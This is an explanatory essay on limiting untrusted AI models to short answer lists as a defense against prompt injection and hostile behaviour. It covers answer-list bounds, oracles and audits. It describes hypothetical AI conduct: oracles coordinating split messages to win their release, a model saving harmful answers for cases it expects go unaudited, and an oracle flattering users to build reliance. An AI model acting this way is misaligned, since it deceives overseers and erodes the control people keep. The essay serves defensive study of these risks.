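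Garby and colleagues object that when FIDES lets a small value through, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether this was an intended exception or a leak. In LLMbda, their small programming language for AI agents, each exception is an explicit command in the program. One version of the command compares the value with a fixed list of n permitted values. If the value is on the list, the program may treat it as trusted. Otherwise it stays untrusted, and any tool that requires trusted data rejects it. One use of this command therefore lets through at most log₂ n bits. The list has to be part of the program, because a list that arrived while the program was running could contain anything.

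In one example from Garby and colleagues, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the agent uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The sender can influence which category appears but can't write the subject line. Garby and colleagues have computer-checked proofs that marking data as trusted in this way can't expose secrets. They have not yet proved a formal version of the log₂ n limit.

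A fixed list would not have worked for the banking tasks used to test the agent, because the agent had to take account numbers and amounts from files, and nobody can list those in advance. It used the unrestricted command instead. Two of 432 attacks succeeded when the agent ran on one of three models, and none of the 864 attacks succeeded when it ran on the other two.

Other successors to FIDES have taken opposite approaches. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) allows no exception for small values. Anything a quarantined model returns, even a single "yes", stays as untrusted as the material the model read, and so does any action that depends on it. If a plan fails the checks, the system stops without retrying. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 53% to 29%. Most of the loss came from legitimate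 plans that needed outside information.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets the user vouch for untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but the user has to read free text from an untrusted source, and any planted instruction they miss then counts as trusted.

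### A safe format and an acceptable answer

These restrictions can all work as intended and still not prevent a bad outcome. Suppose a council has a quarantined model read each email from its suppliers and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the supplier has changed its bank account. When the answer is "yes", software copies the new account number from the email into the payment system, and no planning model reads it. A fraudster then writes in a supplier's name. The model's "yes" is on the list of allowed answers, carries one bit and contains no instructions, but the next payment of £40,000 goes to the fraudster.

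The council could keep the question and the list but have a clerk respond to each "yes" by phoning the supplier on the number already on file. A false "yes" would then waste ten minutes, while a false "no" would leave the old account in place, the same result as not asking.

Restricting the format ensures that the council receives only an answer from the list, but whether the outcome is acceptable depends on what the council does with that answer, since the same "yes" can lead to either the £40,000 or the ten minutes.

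Lampson also treated leaking data and doing the job badly as separate problems, and saw no general technical solution to the second short of certifying the program. Wrong output does at least give a dissatisfied customer evidence for a claim. The roofing clerk may not have even that evidence, because nobody at the council has time to read the bids, and the contract alone wouldn't show that the council had hired the worse builder.

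A rule that allows yes-or-no values because they carry little information therefore also needs to specify which actions they may affect. FIDES checks every tool call against a policy, so the council could allow a "yes" from an untrusted email to be used to create a calendar event but not to change a bank account.

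## What many answers can do together

A model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still produce text of any length if somebody asks it enough questions. In an alphabet of 32 symbols, five yes-or-no answers pick out one symbol, so 500 answers spell a sentence of 100 characters. Somebody could get a whole program from the model by asking "Is the first bit of the program a 1?" and repeating the question for each later bit. Each reply would be a permitted answer, but together the replies would form unrestricted text from an untrusted model.

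A rule against asking about the contents of a text would stop this, but other cases look less like dictation. Suppose a council's lawyers write a building contract with 20 clauses, prepare four versions of each clause, and let the model choose among them. Each version is sound if the other 19 clauses are the standard ones. But the model can assemble about 1.1 trillion different contracts, and the lawyers have read only a handful. One version of clause 4 pays the builder in full on completion, and one version of clause 17 lets the builder decide when the work is complete. A contract with both would let the builder collect full payment for unfinished work.

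Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same problem with messages. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but people would read the two together, and nobody has checked the 1,024 possible pairs. Each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both oracles released.

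Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest two remedies. The first is to reward an oracle only for its next answer, so that it gains nothing by giving a worse answer now to set up a later one. The second is to verify each answer, and settle its reward, before asking the next question. For example, suppose the 10 bits give the location of a water leak on a map of 32 rows and 32 columns. If each row has its own metered pipe, engineers can confirm the row before they ask for the column. But if the 10 bits are a safe's combination, nobody can test the first half alone.

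Separate rewards help only if the system pursues its rewards in the way its designers intended. A model with other aims may ignore them, and two copies of it could follow the same plan without communicating. Verification works regardless of the model's aims. If only one row is correct and the engineers reject all the others, the model can't get them to accept a different one. If four rows would pass the engineers' test, the model can still choose among them, which gives it 2 bits of influence.

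### Three bounds on the harm

When people can't verify each answer, they can still work out an upper limit on the harm a hostile model could do by choosing bad answers. That limit depends on how the harms from individual answers combine.

Take a single question first. A trusted source supplies k options, such as contracts that the council's lawyers have drafted, and the model picks one. Some drafts contain a flaw that the lawyers missed. Let H₁ to H_k be the harm that each draft would do, and let h be the average harm of a draft. If no draft can do less than zero harm, then

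harm of the chosen draft ≤ H₁ + H₂ + … + H_k,

because the chosen draft is one of the terms on the right and the other terms can't reduce the total. Averaging both sides gives

expected harm ≤ kh.

Suppose 1% of drafts contain a flaw that costs £20,000, so h is £200. If the council picks one of five drafts at random, it loses £200 on average. A hostile model picks a flawed draft whenever there is one. If flaws occur independently, at least one of the five drafts is flawed 4.9% of the time, so the average loss is £980, just under the bound of £1,000. If the lawyers copied all five drafts from one template, either all or none would have the flaw, and the model's pick would lose no more on average than a random one.

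The bound holds only if the model has no influence on the drafts and hidden gains are not allowed to cancel hidden losses. Suppose half of all drafts would save the council an unexpected £10,000 and the other half would cost it £10,000. The average harm is zero, so the formula would give a bound of zero. But a hostile model with five drafts to choose from will almost always find a costly one, and the council will lose £9,375 on average. The council must therefore count only the losses when it calculates h, which in this example makes h £5,000 and the bound £25,000.

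The *quantilizer*, an AI design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on similar arithmetic. It starts from a distribution of actions that people regard as fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from, say, the top 10%. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the original distribution, or at most 100 times if the system picks from the top 1%.

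The factor of ten arises because the quantilizer discards 90% of the distribution, which makes everything left ten times as likely. *When to use quantilization* states the guarantee in terms of this ratio, and explains that no other way of choosing achieves more of the stated goal under the same limit on the ratio. Similarly, choosing among k drafts makes any particular draft at most k times as likely to be signed as it would be if the lawyers had written only one.

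A quantilizer works only if it actually chooses at random, which nobody can assume of an untrusted model. A model picking from a list of drafts can choose however it likes, because the number of drafts and the care that went into them limit what its choice can do. Both methods are only as good as the distribution or drafts they start from. MIRI warns that quantilization depends strongly on how people specify the distribution.

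Now suppose the council asks T questions. If the harms simply add up, the total expected harm is at most

Tkh.

With five drafts a month for a year, that is 12 × £1,000 = £12,000. The drafts for each question must still have an average harm of at most h, whatever the model chose before. This would no longer be true if the lawyers based each month's drafts on the last contract the council signed, because a flaw the model picked in January would be in all five drafts in February.

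Worst-case limits add up in the same way. The council was willing to lose £15,000 on the library roof. If it accepts the same limit for each of 12 buildings, it could lose £180,000, which is what builder A charges for a whole roof.

Several answers can together cause more harm than the sum of the harms each would cause alone. Suppose only four roads lead to a hospital, and each week the council asks the model which one to close for repairs that last two months. Closing one road delays ambulances by a minute, but after four weeks all four could be closed, and ambulances could not reach the hospital.

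For cases like this, imagine fixing a whole sequence of answers before anyone knows what situation will arise. Let d be the highest probability that any such sequence ends in disaster. With k answers to each of T questions, there are k^T sequences. A hostile model can cause a disaster only if at least one of them would be disastrous in the situation that actually arises. The probability of that is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so

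probability of disaster ≤ k^T × d.

The table shows this bound for four answers per question and a d of one in a million.

| Questions | Possible sequences | Bound on the probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 16,384 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 26% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | None, since the formula gives more than 100% |

After ten questions the real risk may still be tiny, but this argument can no longer show it.

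Each extra bit doubles the bound, so it is useful to count bits. Five questions with four answers each, ten yes-or-no questions and one question with 1,024 answers all carry 10 bits, so they have the same bound if d is the same. The bound for quantilizers grows in a similar way, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% six times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

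The hardest part is finding d. The formula also holds if d is the average over all the sequences, since only their sum matters. The council can estimate this average by simulating random situations, giving random answers and counting the disasters. If three million runs produced none, the council could be about 95% confident that d was below one in a million. This estimate applies only to the kinds of situations simulated. When there are few sequences, it is better to test them all, as the ticket company did with its 125.

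### The same bound in statistics

Statisticians use the third bound for a different problem. Analysts often set aside part of their data, called a holdout set, to test what they find in the rest. They learn a little about the holdout set from each test. If they use the results to decide what to try next, they may end up with a finding that is true only of the holdout set.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 records for the analysis and another 10,000 for the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so nobody could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst chose 500 numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined them into a prediction rule. The rule appeared to be more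 than 63% accurate, even on the holdout set, although each check was reasonable and nobody was trying to cheat.

Their theorem about this problem applies directly to answer lists. Let S be the data, and let A be any procedure that reads S and returns one of N possible outputs. For each output y, let R(y) be the set of all data for which y would be a bad output. If every fixed y has a probability of at most β of being bad, then

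P(S is in R(A(S))) ≤ N × β.

For the council, S is the situation, A is the untrusted model, y is a sequence of answers and β is d. With several steps, N is the product of the number of outputs at each step, which gives k^T. The theorem holds however A works, even if A is hostile. Each step may also depend on earlier outputs, so the council can let one answer influence its next question, as long as its estimate of d allows for this.

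Dwork and colleagues also found a way to ask more questions safely. SparseValidate, their method for yes-or-no tests, limits both the total number of questions, m, and the number of replies that differ from the usual one, B. It stops replying when it reaches either limit. There are therefore at most m^B possible sequences of replies, which can be far fewer than the 2^m possible without the second limit.

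The council could do something similar with a question that has four possible answers, one of which is "change nothing". Suppose it asks 20 times but allows only two changes. After the second change, its software treats every answer as "change nothing". The number of possible sequences is then

1 + (20 × 3) + (190 × 9) = 1,771,

where the terms count the sequences with no change, one change and two changes. Without the limit there would be over a trillion. If d is one in a million, the bound after 20 questions is about 0.18%, and this already allows for a model that saves both changes for the worst possible days. Unlike a quota, this limit lets the model make no changes at all. It is useful only when "change nothing" is usually the right answer, because an honest model that sees a third necessary change can't make it.

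### People who come to rely on the answers

All these bounds depend on people responding to the 500th answer as they did to the first. But a clerk who has received good advice for a year may stop waiting for the solicitor's check, and the answer "B" then leads to an action nobody approved.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how reliance of this kind could grow. In one example, a driver starts using an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without them. The driver still wants to go to the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

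Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from one round to the next according to

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as ε rises because there is less behaviour left to capture. If η is 0.1 and nothing fades, reliance goes from 0 to 10%, then 19%, then 27%. If δ is 0.05, it levels off at η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

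Oberman assumes that the oracle receives approval from its user in each round, and that users who rely on it more rate the same answer higher. The oracle can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. In the main example, a reliance-building answer receives 0.1 units less approval now and increases reliance by 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Full reliance adds one unit of approval per round.

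Starting from no reliance, the first such answer therefore earns 0.01 in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the oracle values the future. If it values each round at γ times the one before, the later approval is worth

0.01 × γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.95 this is 0.19, more than the cost of 0.1. The oracle breaks even at a γ of about 0.91. If nothing interrupts it at γ = 0.95, the oracle does best to build reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%, and then stop, because the remaining gains are too small to cover the cost.

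A check at launch would not prevent this. Suppose the developer confirms that people currently ignore the oracle, and adds a rule that no message may shift their behaviour by more than the current level of reliance. Oberman shows that every message passes this rule automatically. If a person follows advice 10% of the time, one message can change at most 10% of their behaviour, and when reliance reaches 80%, the rule allows a change of up to 80%. In the example, the share of value that the person can no longer guarantee equals ε, and a patient enough oracle will raise ε above any level short of 100%. The developer therefore can't derive a limit on the loss from the launch check without knowing how far ahead the oracle plans.

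### Caps and resets

A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level regardless of what the oracle does. For instance, a council could ignore the model's answer in a random 19 of every 20 decisions and use its old method. Oberman proves that with a cap of c, a person who otherwise follows their own best plan loses at most

c/(1 − γ)²

in value, if each round is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is now the person's own discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 5%, the limit is 5 out of a possible 10. A small cap can permit such a large loss because the oracle gets a chance to do harm in every round, and one bad decision can spoil all the rounds that follow.

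Another of Oberman's examples has a good state and a bad state, and nobody can leave the bad one. Under the 5% cap, a hostile oracle has a 5% chance each round of moving the person to the bad state. The expected loss is 3.1 out of 10, and after 14 rounds the person is more likely than not to be in the bad state. The cap doesn't always remove the oracle's incentive to build reliance, since the oracle may still gain by raising reliance as far as the cap.

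A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. In the main example, the oracle's decision changes between sessions of 15 and 16 rounds. An answer that builds reliance in the first round of a 15-round session pays off in the 14 rounds that follow, and the extra approval is worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097.

This total is less than the 0.1 the oracle would lose by building reliance, so it never does so. A 16th round adds another term, which raises the total to 0.102 and makes building reliance worthwhile.

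The incentive to build reliance begins at 16 rounds, but the harm is small at that point and grows gradually as sessions get longer. In a 16-round session, the oracle gives one reliance-building answer, and reliance rises to 1%. By the same arithmetic, it would give 27 such answers in a 50-round session, and reliance would reach about 24%.

The result also applies only to an oracle that seeks approval. A hostile one could build reliance throughout a 15-round session and reach 13%, since losing some approval may not deter it. Like a cap, a reset does not reverse decisions that people have already made. Users also still remember earlier sessions after the AI system's memory is cleared. Oberman allows for this by letting reliance start high after a reset if the user is trusting, but the calculation for 15 and 16 rounds assumes that it starts from zero.

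Oberman calls the reliance equation "deliberately a caricature" and chose the numbers to illustrate it. The analysis shows that a launch check can fail and explains why a time limit might help. It gives no basis for choosing 15 rounds in a real office.

### Whether this applies to a short list

Part of the analysis relies on an assumption called *Echo*, that the oracle can recommend anything the person could do. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, which can write almost anything. Oberman uses it to prove that greater reliance never improves what a person can guarantee for themselves.

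The proof usually doesn't apply to a short list, because the list leaves out some of the person's options. The town clerk could phone one of builder B's former customers, ask the surveyor to visit again or wait a week, and the model can't recommend any of these. In Oberman's example, a person can do A or B, and A would serve the oracle's goal better, but the oracle can only recommend B. The more the person relies on the oracle, the more often they do B, which works against the oracle's goal. So with a short list, greater reliance does not always give the oracle more power.

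The limit on losses under a cap still holds without Echo. The choice between 15 and 16 rounds is also unaffected, because it depends only on approval and reliance. That example has just three messages and two human actions, so a short list of messages can satisfy Echo if the person also has few options.

The check on a list assumes full reliance, meaning that the clerk always does what the answer says. Once a list has passed, a clerk who follows the answers more often can't push any single outcome past the limit, as long as the actions stay the same. The model also has little opportunity to flatter anyone with "A" or "B". It could still earn trust by answering well for a year. Oberman's equation leaves out this possibility because it treats reliance as independent of the quality of the advice.

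The greater danger is that relying on the model changes how the clerk works. The clerk may skip the solicitor's check, or start asking the model questions whose answers nobody has checked. The clerk may also get worse at judging bids through lack of practice. Oberman calls this atrophy and leaves it for later work, noting that neither caps nor resets would limit it.

Atrophy would also weaken the council's limit, which compares each outcome with what the clerk would have done alone. As the clerk's judgement gets worse, the limit allows worse answers. The council can avoid this by writing down how it made decisions before it had the model and keeping that as the baseline.

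### Budgets, resets and checks on the whole sequence

The third bound lets the council set a budget of questions. If it will accept a probability of disaster of at most r, it can ask

T ≤ log(r/d) / log k

questions. With r = 1%, d = one in a million and k = 4, this gives 6.6, so the council can ask six. It must count every question whose consequences could combine, even if different departments ask them or use different copies of the model. If the highways office closes roads and the ambulance service lets the same model choose where to station its vehicles, their questions belong to one budget.

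The council can start a new budget once the earlier answers have no remaining effects that could combine with later ones. For the hospital, this means waiting until all four roads are open again. Clearing the model's memory is not enough, because that doesn't reopen a closed road. Restarting helps because the bounds for separate budgets add instead of multiplying. Each set of six questions has a bound of 0.41%, so ten sets have a bound of about 4%, whereas the formula gives no useful bound for 60 questions in a row. The estimate of d must hold separately for each set.

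The council could have the clerk judge every sixth contract without the model and compare the results with the clerk's earlier work. This would keep the clerk in practice and show whether the skill was fading. Somebody should also review the files to see whether the solicitor is still doing the checks.

The most useful precaution is to compare the combined result with the original baseline before carrying out each new answer. If the council compares it only with last month's position, a model can make things slightly worse each time and still pass every check.

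Software can refuse any road closure that would leave fewer than two routes to the hospital. The model then can't cut off the hospital by closing roads, however many questions the council asks, and nobody needs to estimate d for that danger. Such a rule is better than a budget, but people can write one only if they know which combinations are dangerous. A lawyer can read the assembled building contract before anyone signs it. The lawyer has only one contract to read instead of 1.1 trillion, but may still miss how clause 4 interacts with clause 17.

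## Finding out whether the answers are any good

A model that answers "B" every time the council needs a roof never breaks the council's limit, but it may cost the council £10,000 a roof for no benefit. To find out whether the answers are worth having, the council has to compare them with what happened.

It can do this without making its safety depend on the result, as long as it decides beforehand what a result may change. After a bad result, it can stop asking and return to the baseline. After a good one, it can keep asking the same question, with the same list, actions and checks. It shouldn't drop the solicitor's check because the model has done well for a year, since the same model could give the worst permitted answer tomorrow.

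### Scoring answers after the event

Armstrong proposed scoring a selective oracle after the outcome is known, and called the result a *confirmed selective oracle*. After it picks one of the 1,000 stocks, people wait until the year is over and type in that stock's actual rank. The oracle's only goal is to make that number as small as possible. Nobody has to define truth or follow an argument. But the goal is dangerous in itself, because a capable system could also get a low number by influencing whoever types it. Armstrong therefore wanted the oracle physically isolated, with no clarifying questions and a complete reset between uses.

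Armstrong and O'Rourke turn the rank into a reward,

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of stocks on the list and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one. The best stock earns 1, the worst earns 0, and a random pick earns 0.5 on average.

An untrusted model may ignore this reward, but people can still use the score as a record. A model that averages 0.5 over many questions does no better than picking at random.

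For some choices, there is no way to look up how the model's pick ranks among the options. If a foundation funds the research project that the model picks, and the project goes well, nobody knows how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project drawn at random from the list, and rewarding the model according to how much better its own choice turns out. *Contest* applies this to a million possible projects on AI safety, with people judging the two teams after a year. Because both teams get money, the model isn't rewarded for the effect of the funding itself. The judges shouldn't know which team the model chose, in case they favour it. The main drawback is that half the budget goes to a random project.

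### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A score is misleading if naming an answer helps to make it right, as with the cafés in the tourist guide. This can happen when a question is not top answer preserving, meaning that its best answer depends on whether people hear the oracle's answer. A high score may then reflect the oracle's influence rather than its knowledge.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the forecast, and the true probability becomes

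f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if made. Suppose the AI earns the quadratic score, 2q − p² − (1 − p)², where p is its forecast and q is the probability it gave to whatever happened. This score rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect the outcome. Here it gives the following results:

| Published forecast of a run | True probability once published | Expected score |
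|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that maximised its score would forecast that a bank run was certain, and its readers' reactions would make one almost certain. If the probability of a run without any forecast is 10%, the best forecast is 10% if unpublished and 100% if published, so the question is not top answer preserving. Limiting the answers to "10%" and "90%" would remove the false certainty, but both forecasts earn the same score, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the one less likely to cause a run.

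Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can influence outcomes, any score designed to reward honest forecasts will in some cases be highest for an inaccurate one. For yes-or-no questions, if forecasts have only limited influence, designers can choose a score that makes the error as small as they like, but they can't do this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) examines this possibility for an oracle that many investors follow. If they all buy the named stock on the first day, less of the rise is left for the rest of the year. For reasons like this, Armstrong accepted that his oracle might only name a top-ten stock. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when a forecast is a warning, people want it to turn out wrong. If a model correctly identifies the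 bridge that is about to crack, and engineers repair it in time, a simple scoring rule would count the answer as wrong.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* avoids these problems by earning rewards only for answers that have no readers. It works in four steps.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer o.
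2. With some small probability, software hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*, E.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The software waits until it can measure F, then scores the answer and pays the reward.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

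where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because whenever it has readers its reward is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on their 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. When there was no erasure, the published forecast raised the profit. For example, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was the company's number, and it learned only from erasures.

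The oracle's error fell to zero on the hidden answers but not on the answers people read. By the experiment's formula, a fully trained network's published forecasts would always be too low, with the actual profit 1.3 times the forecast and an average squared error of about 19. The oracle was working as intended, since it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its forecasts, and it had no incentive to inflate them.

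Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it is already in a world where somebody has read it. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors see the answer too. A forecast of either 10% or 90% would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead give a range, set by a rule that leaves it no choice. In simple cases, one end of the range is the value expected without a forecast. The other is the value reached by taking that first value as a forecast, working out what would happen if people saw it, using the result as the next forecast, and repeating until the forecast stops changing. For the company on course for a profit of 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5. A version that covers every self-fulfilling answer gives the founder a range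 of 10% to 90%, which is hard to plan around. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) keeps to a single answer and uses explicit, audited criteria to choose among the self-fulfilling ones.

A counterfactual oracle can take only questions whose answers software can score. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

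The design also puts no limit on what the oracle may write, so its safety depends on the reward. One *Contest* entry had a counterfactual oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum. Someone asked what would happen if, in the world without the prediction, another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people. An accurate oracle would then pass on the manipulation.

With an answer list, the council can use the erasure without relying on the reward. It hides a random tenth of the answers, takes the default action in those cases, and later checks whether the hidden answers were right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI to assume that its answer will have no influence, which doesn't require deleting anything. But without real deletions, the council would have no cases in which to check such answers.

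### How many cases an audit needs

An audit is quickest when it uses cases whose answers people already know. *Tampered ML* (2026), for example, has models choose between an original research design and a version with a flaw added. The council could use old contracts whose outcomes are known, though the model's training data may cover some of them.

Suppose each case has five options and one right answer, so a random pick is right 20% of the time. How many cases would show that a model with a true rate of 30% is better than that? Suppose the council accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that is only guessing, and wants an 80% chance of passing the better one. The usual approximation is

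n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the chance rate, p₁ is the true rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.3,

n = [(0.658 + 0.386) / 0.1]² ≈ 109,

or about 110 cases. Guessing gets 22 of those right on average and the better model gets 33. If the council sets the pass mark at 30, a guessing model passes about 4% of the time and the better one a little under 80%.

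| True rate | Cases needed to tell it from 20% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 420 |
| 30% | 110 |
| 40% | 30 |
| 50% | 13 |

A model that beats chance may still not be worth asking. The ticket company gains from asking only if the model's first answer is right more than 25% of the time. If it is right 30% of the time, it takes about 480 cases to show that it is above 25%. Funding projects in pairs is even slower. Each pair takes a year and requires two grants, and if the model's choice beats a random project 65% of the time, it takes about 67 pairs to distinguish this from a coin toss.

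Chance can also be the wrong comparison, because a model can sometimes pick out the right answer from the options alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested this in legal multiple-choice questions by showing models the options without the questions. The council could run its audit once with the bids removed. If the model still gets 35% right, 35% is the baseline for judging its score with the bids included.

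The most important test is to compare the model with the existing method on the same cases. Suppose a council's surveyor looks back at 200 old contracts with two bids each and decides which bid was better. The model and the clerk's rule of taking the cheaper bid agree on 160 of them, so those cases don't show which method is better. On the other 40, the model is right 25 times and the rule 15 times. If the two methods were equally good, the model would still be right on at least 25 of the 40 about 8% of the time, so the council needs more cases. It should also add up the money at stake, since the model's 25 wins could all be on small contracts, such as bus shelters, and the rule's 15 on large ones, such as schools.

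### What a good audit leaves open

A hostile model can answer well whenever it suspects a test. It can also answer well almost all the time. If it saves its harmful answers for one case in 1,000, an audit of 110 cases has about a 90% chance of including none of them, and any that does turn up will look like an ordinary mistake.

Even a model that isn't trying to deceive may answer differently outside the audit. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that models' values shape their estimates, and that models reason for longer when their first estimate falls on the "bad" side of a threshold. A good record on questions about slate and guttering is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will answer a question that touches those values, such as whether to replace a care home's gas boiler.

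The council can make the audit harder to recognise by drawing it from live decisions. Software picks one case in ten at random after the model has answered, so the model can't know which cases will be checked. A surveyor then works out the right answer to each one independently. This gives a fair estimate of how often the model was right over the period audited, but it will still miss most rare failures, and the estimate may not hold next year if the questions change.

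If the audit is too optimistic, the council won't get the benefit it expected and may do worse than the baseline, but by no more than the loss it had already accepted. The check on each answer doesn't rely on the audit unless someone uses the good record as a reason to add an unchecked builder to the list.

### The order of the options

Language models often change their choice when the order of the options changes. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten models built for choosing from a list. On difficult knowledge questions, they compared each model's average accuracy with the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. The second figure was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than the first. Longer lists widened this gap. For OpenAI's model, it was 2.2% with four options and 55.8% with 151.

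Larger general-purpose models are less affected by where the right answer appears among the options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer in each of four positions in turn. For the smallest model, moving it changed accuracy by up to 56.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the change was 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but reached 20.8 in Chinese. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected.

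Those questions had right answers, and reasoning may not help when models choose by preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models explained their reasoning before choosing, and the order effect grew in all four, reversing direction in one. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models picked the better of two texts, order alone decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a conjecture that order matters when a model is unsure between its top few options. If so, the council should expect order to affect the model's choices, because it consults the model only when the bids are close.

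An order effect can also invalidate an audit. Suppose the right answer always comes first in the test cases, and a model picks the first option 30% of the time without reading anything. It scores 30% and will probably pass the council's test of 110 cases. If software shuffles the options for each case, the same model scores 20%.

Shuffling once stops any builder from gaining by coming first in the alphabet, but it doesn't improve the model's choice. To improve the choice, software can ask several times in different orders, using a fresh copy of the model each time, and combine the results. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities that a model gave to each option. The gap between its average accuracy and its accuracy across all the orders tried fell from 10.4 points to 7.0 with two orders, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Correcting for a fixed preference for certain positions didn't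 help, because the effect varied from question to question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found similar variation in a model whose maker says it leans towards the first option. In one study, it leaned towards the second.

Liu and colleagues removed the effect entirely by changing the model so that it reads each option separately. When they trained a model this way from the start, it was as accurate on average as an ordinary one. A council that rents its model from an AI company can't make that change, but it can ask the model each question twice.

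With two bids, the software asks once with builder A first and once with builder B first, translates both replies back into builders' names, and shows the clerk a single result. A hostile model can name the worse builder both times, so asking twice improves only the answers of a model that is trying to help. The replies can differ even when the model isn't guessing. In *Tampered ML*, models that chose the sound design in only one of the two orders had usually identified the real flaw. But the clerk can't see the reasoning, so if the replies differ, the software shows "A" and the clerk signs with the cheaper builder as usual.

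## What is lost by restricting the answers

The *capability cost* of restricting a model to a list of answers is the useful work people lose. For example, if both roofing bids leave out the gutters, a model that can answer only "A", "B" or "neither" can't report the omission to the clerk. A restricted format may also make the model's choice less accurate, and some work doesn't fit a list at all.

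### A test on three AI agents

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured this loss most directly in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They built three AI agents that depend on text an attacker might have written, and compared each with a version in which a quarantined model reads that text. The quarantined model can pass the main model only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists.

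The shopping agent looks for a product on a simulated website with about 1.2 million items. Its quarantined model reads each customer review and gives it two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The main model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews.

The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns the suggested times, chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. It also extracts a description of the meeting, which software copies into the calendar without showing it to the main model.

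The bug-fixing agent works on real bugs in open-source software. Its quarantined model reads a user's bug report, explores the code, and returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three repair sizes, and a list of code locations. Each location consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that hasn't seen the report then writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks one by number, and the main model writes the fix.

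| Agent | Tasks | Success, unrestricted | Success, restricted | Attacks that worked, unrestricted | Attacks that worked, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 100 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

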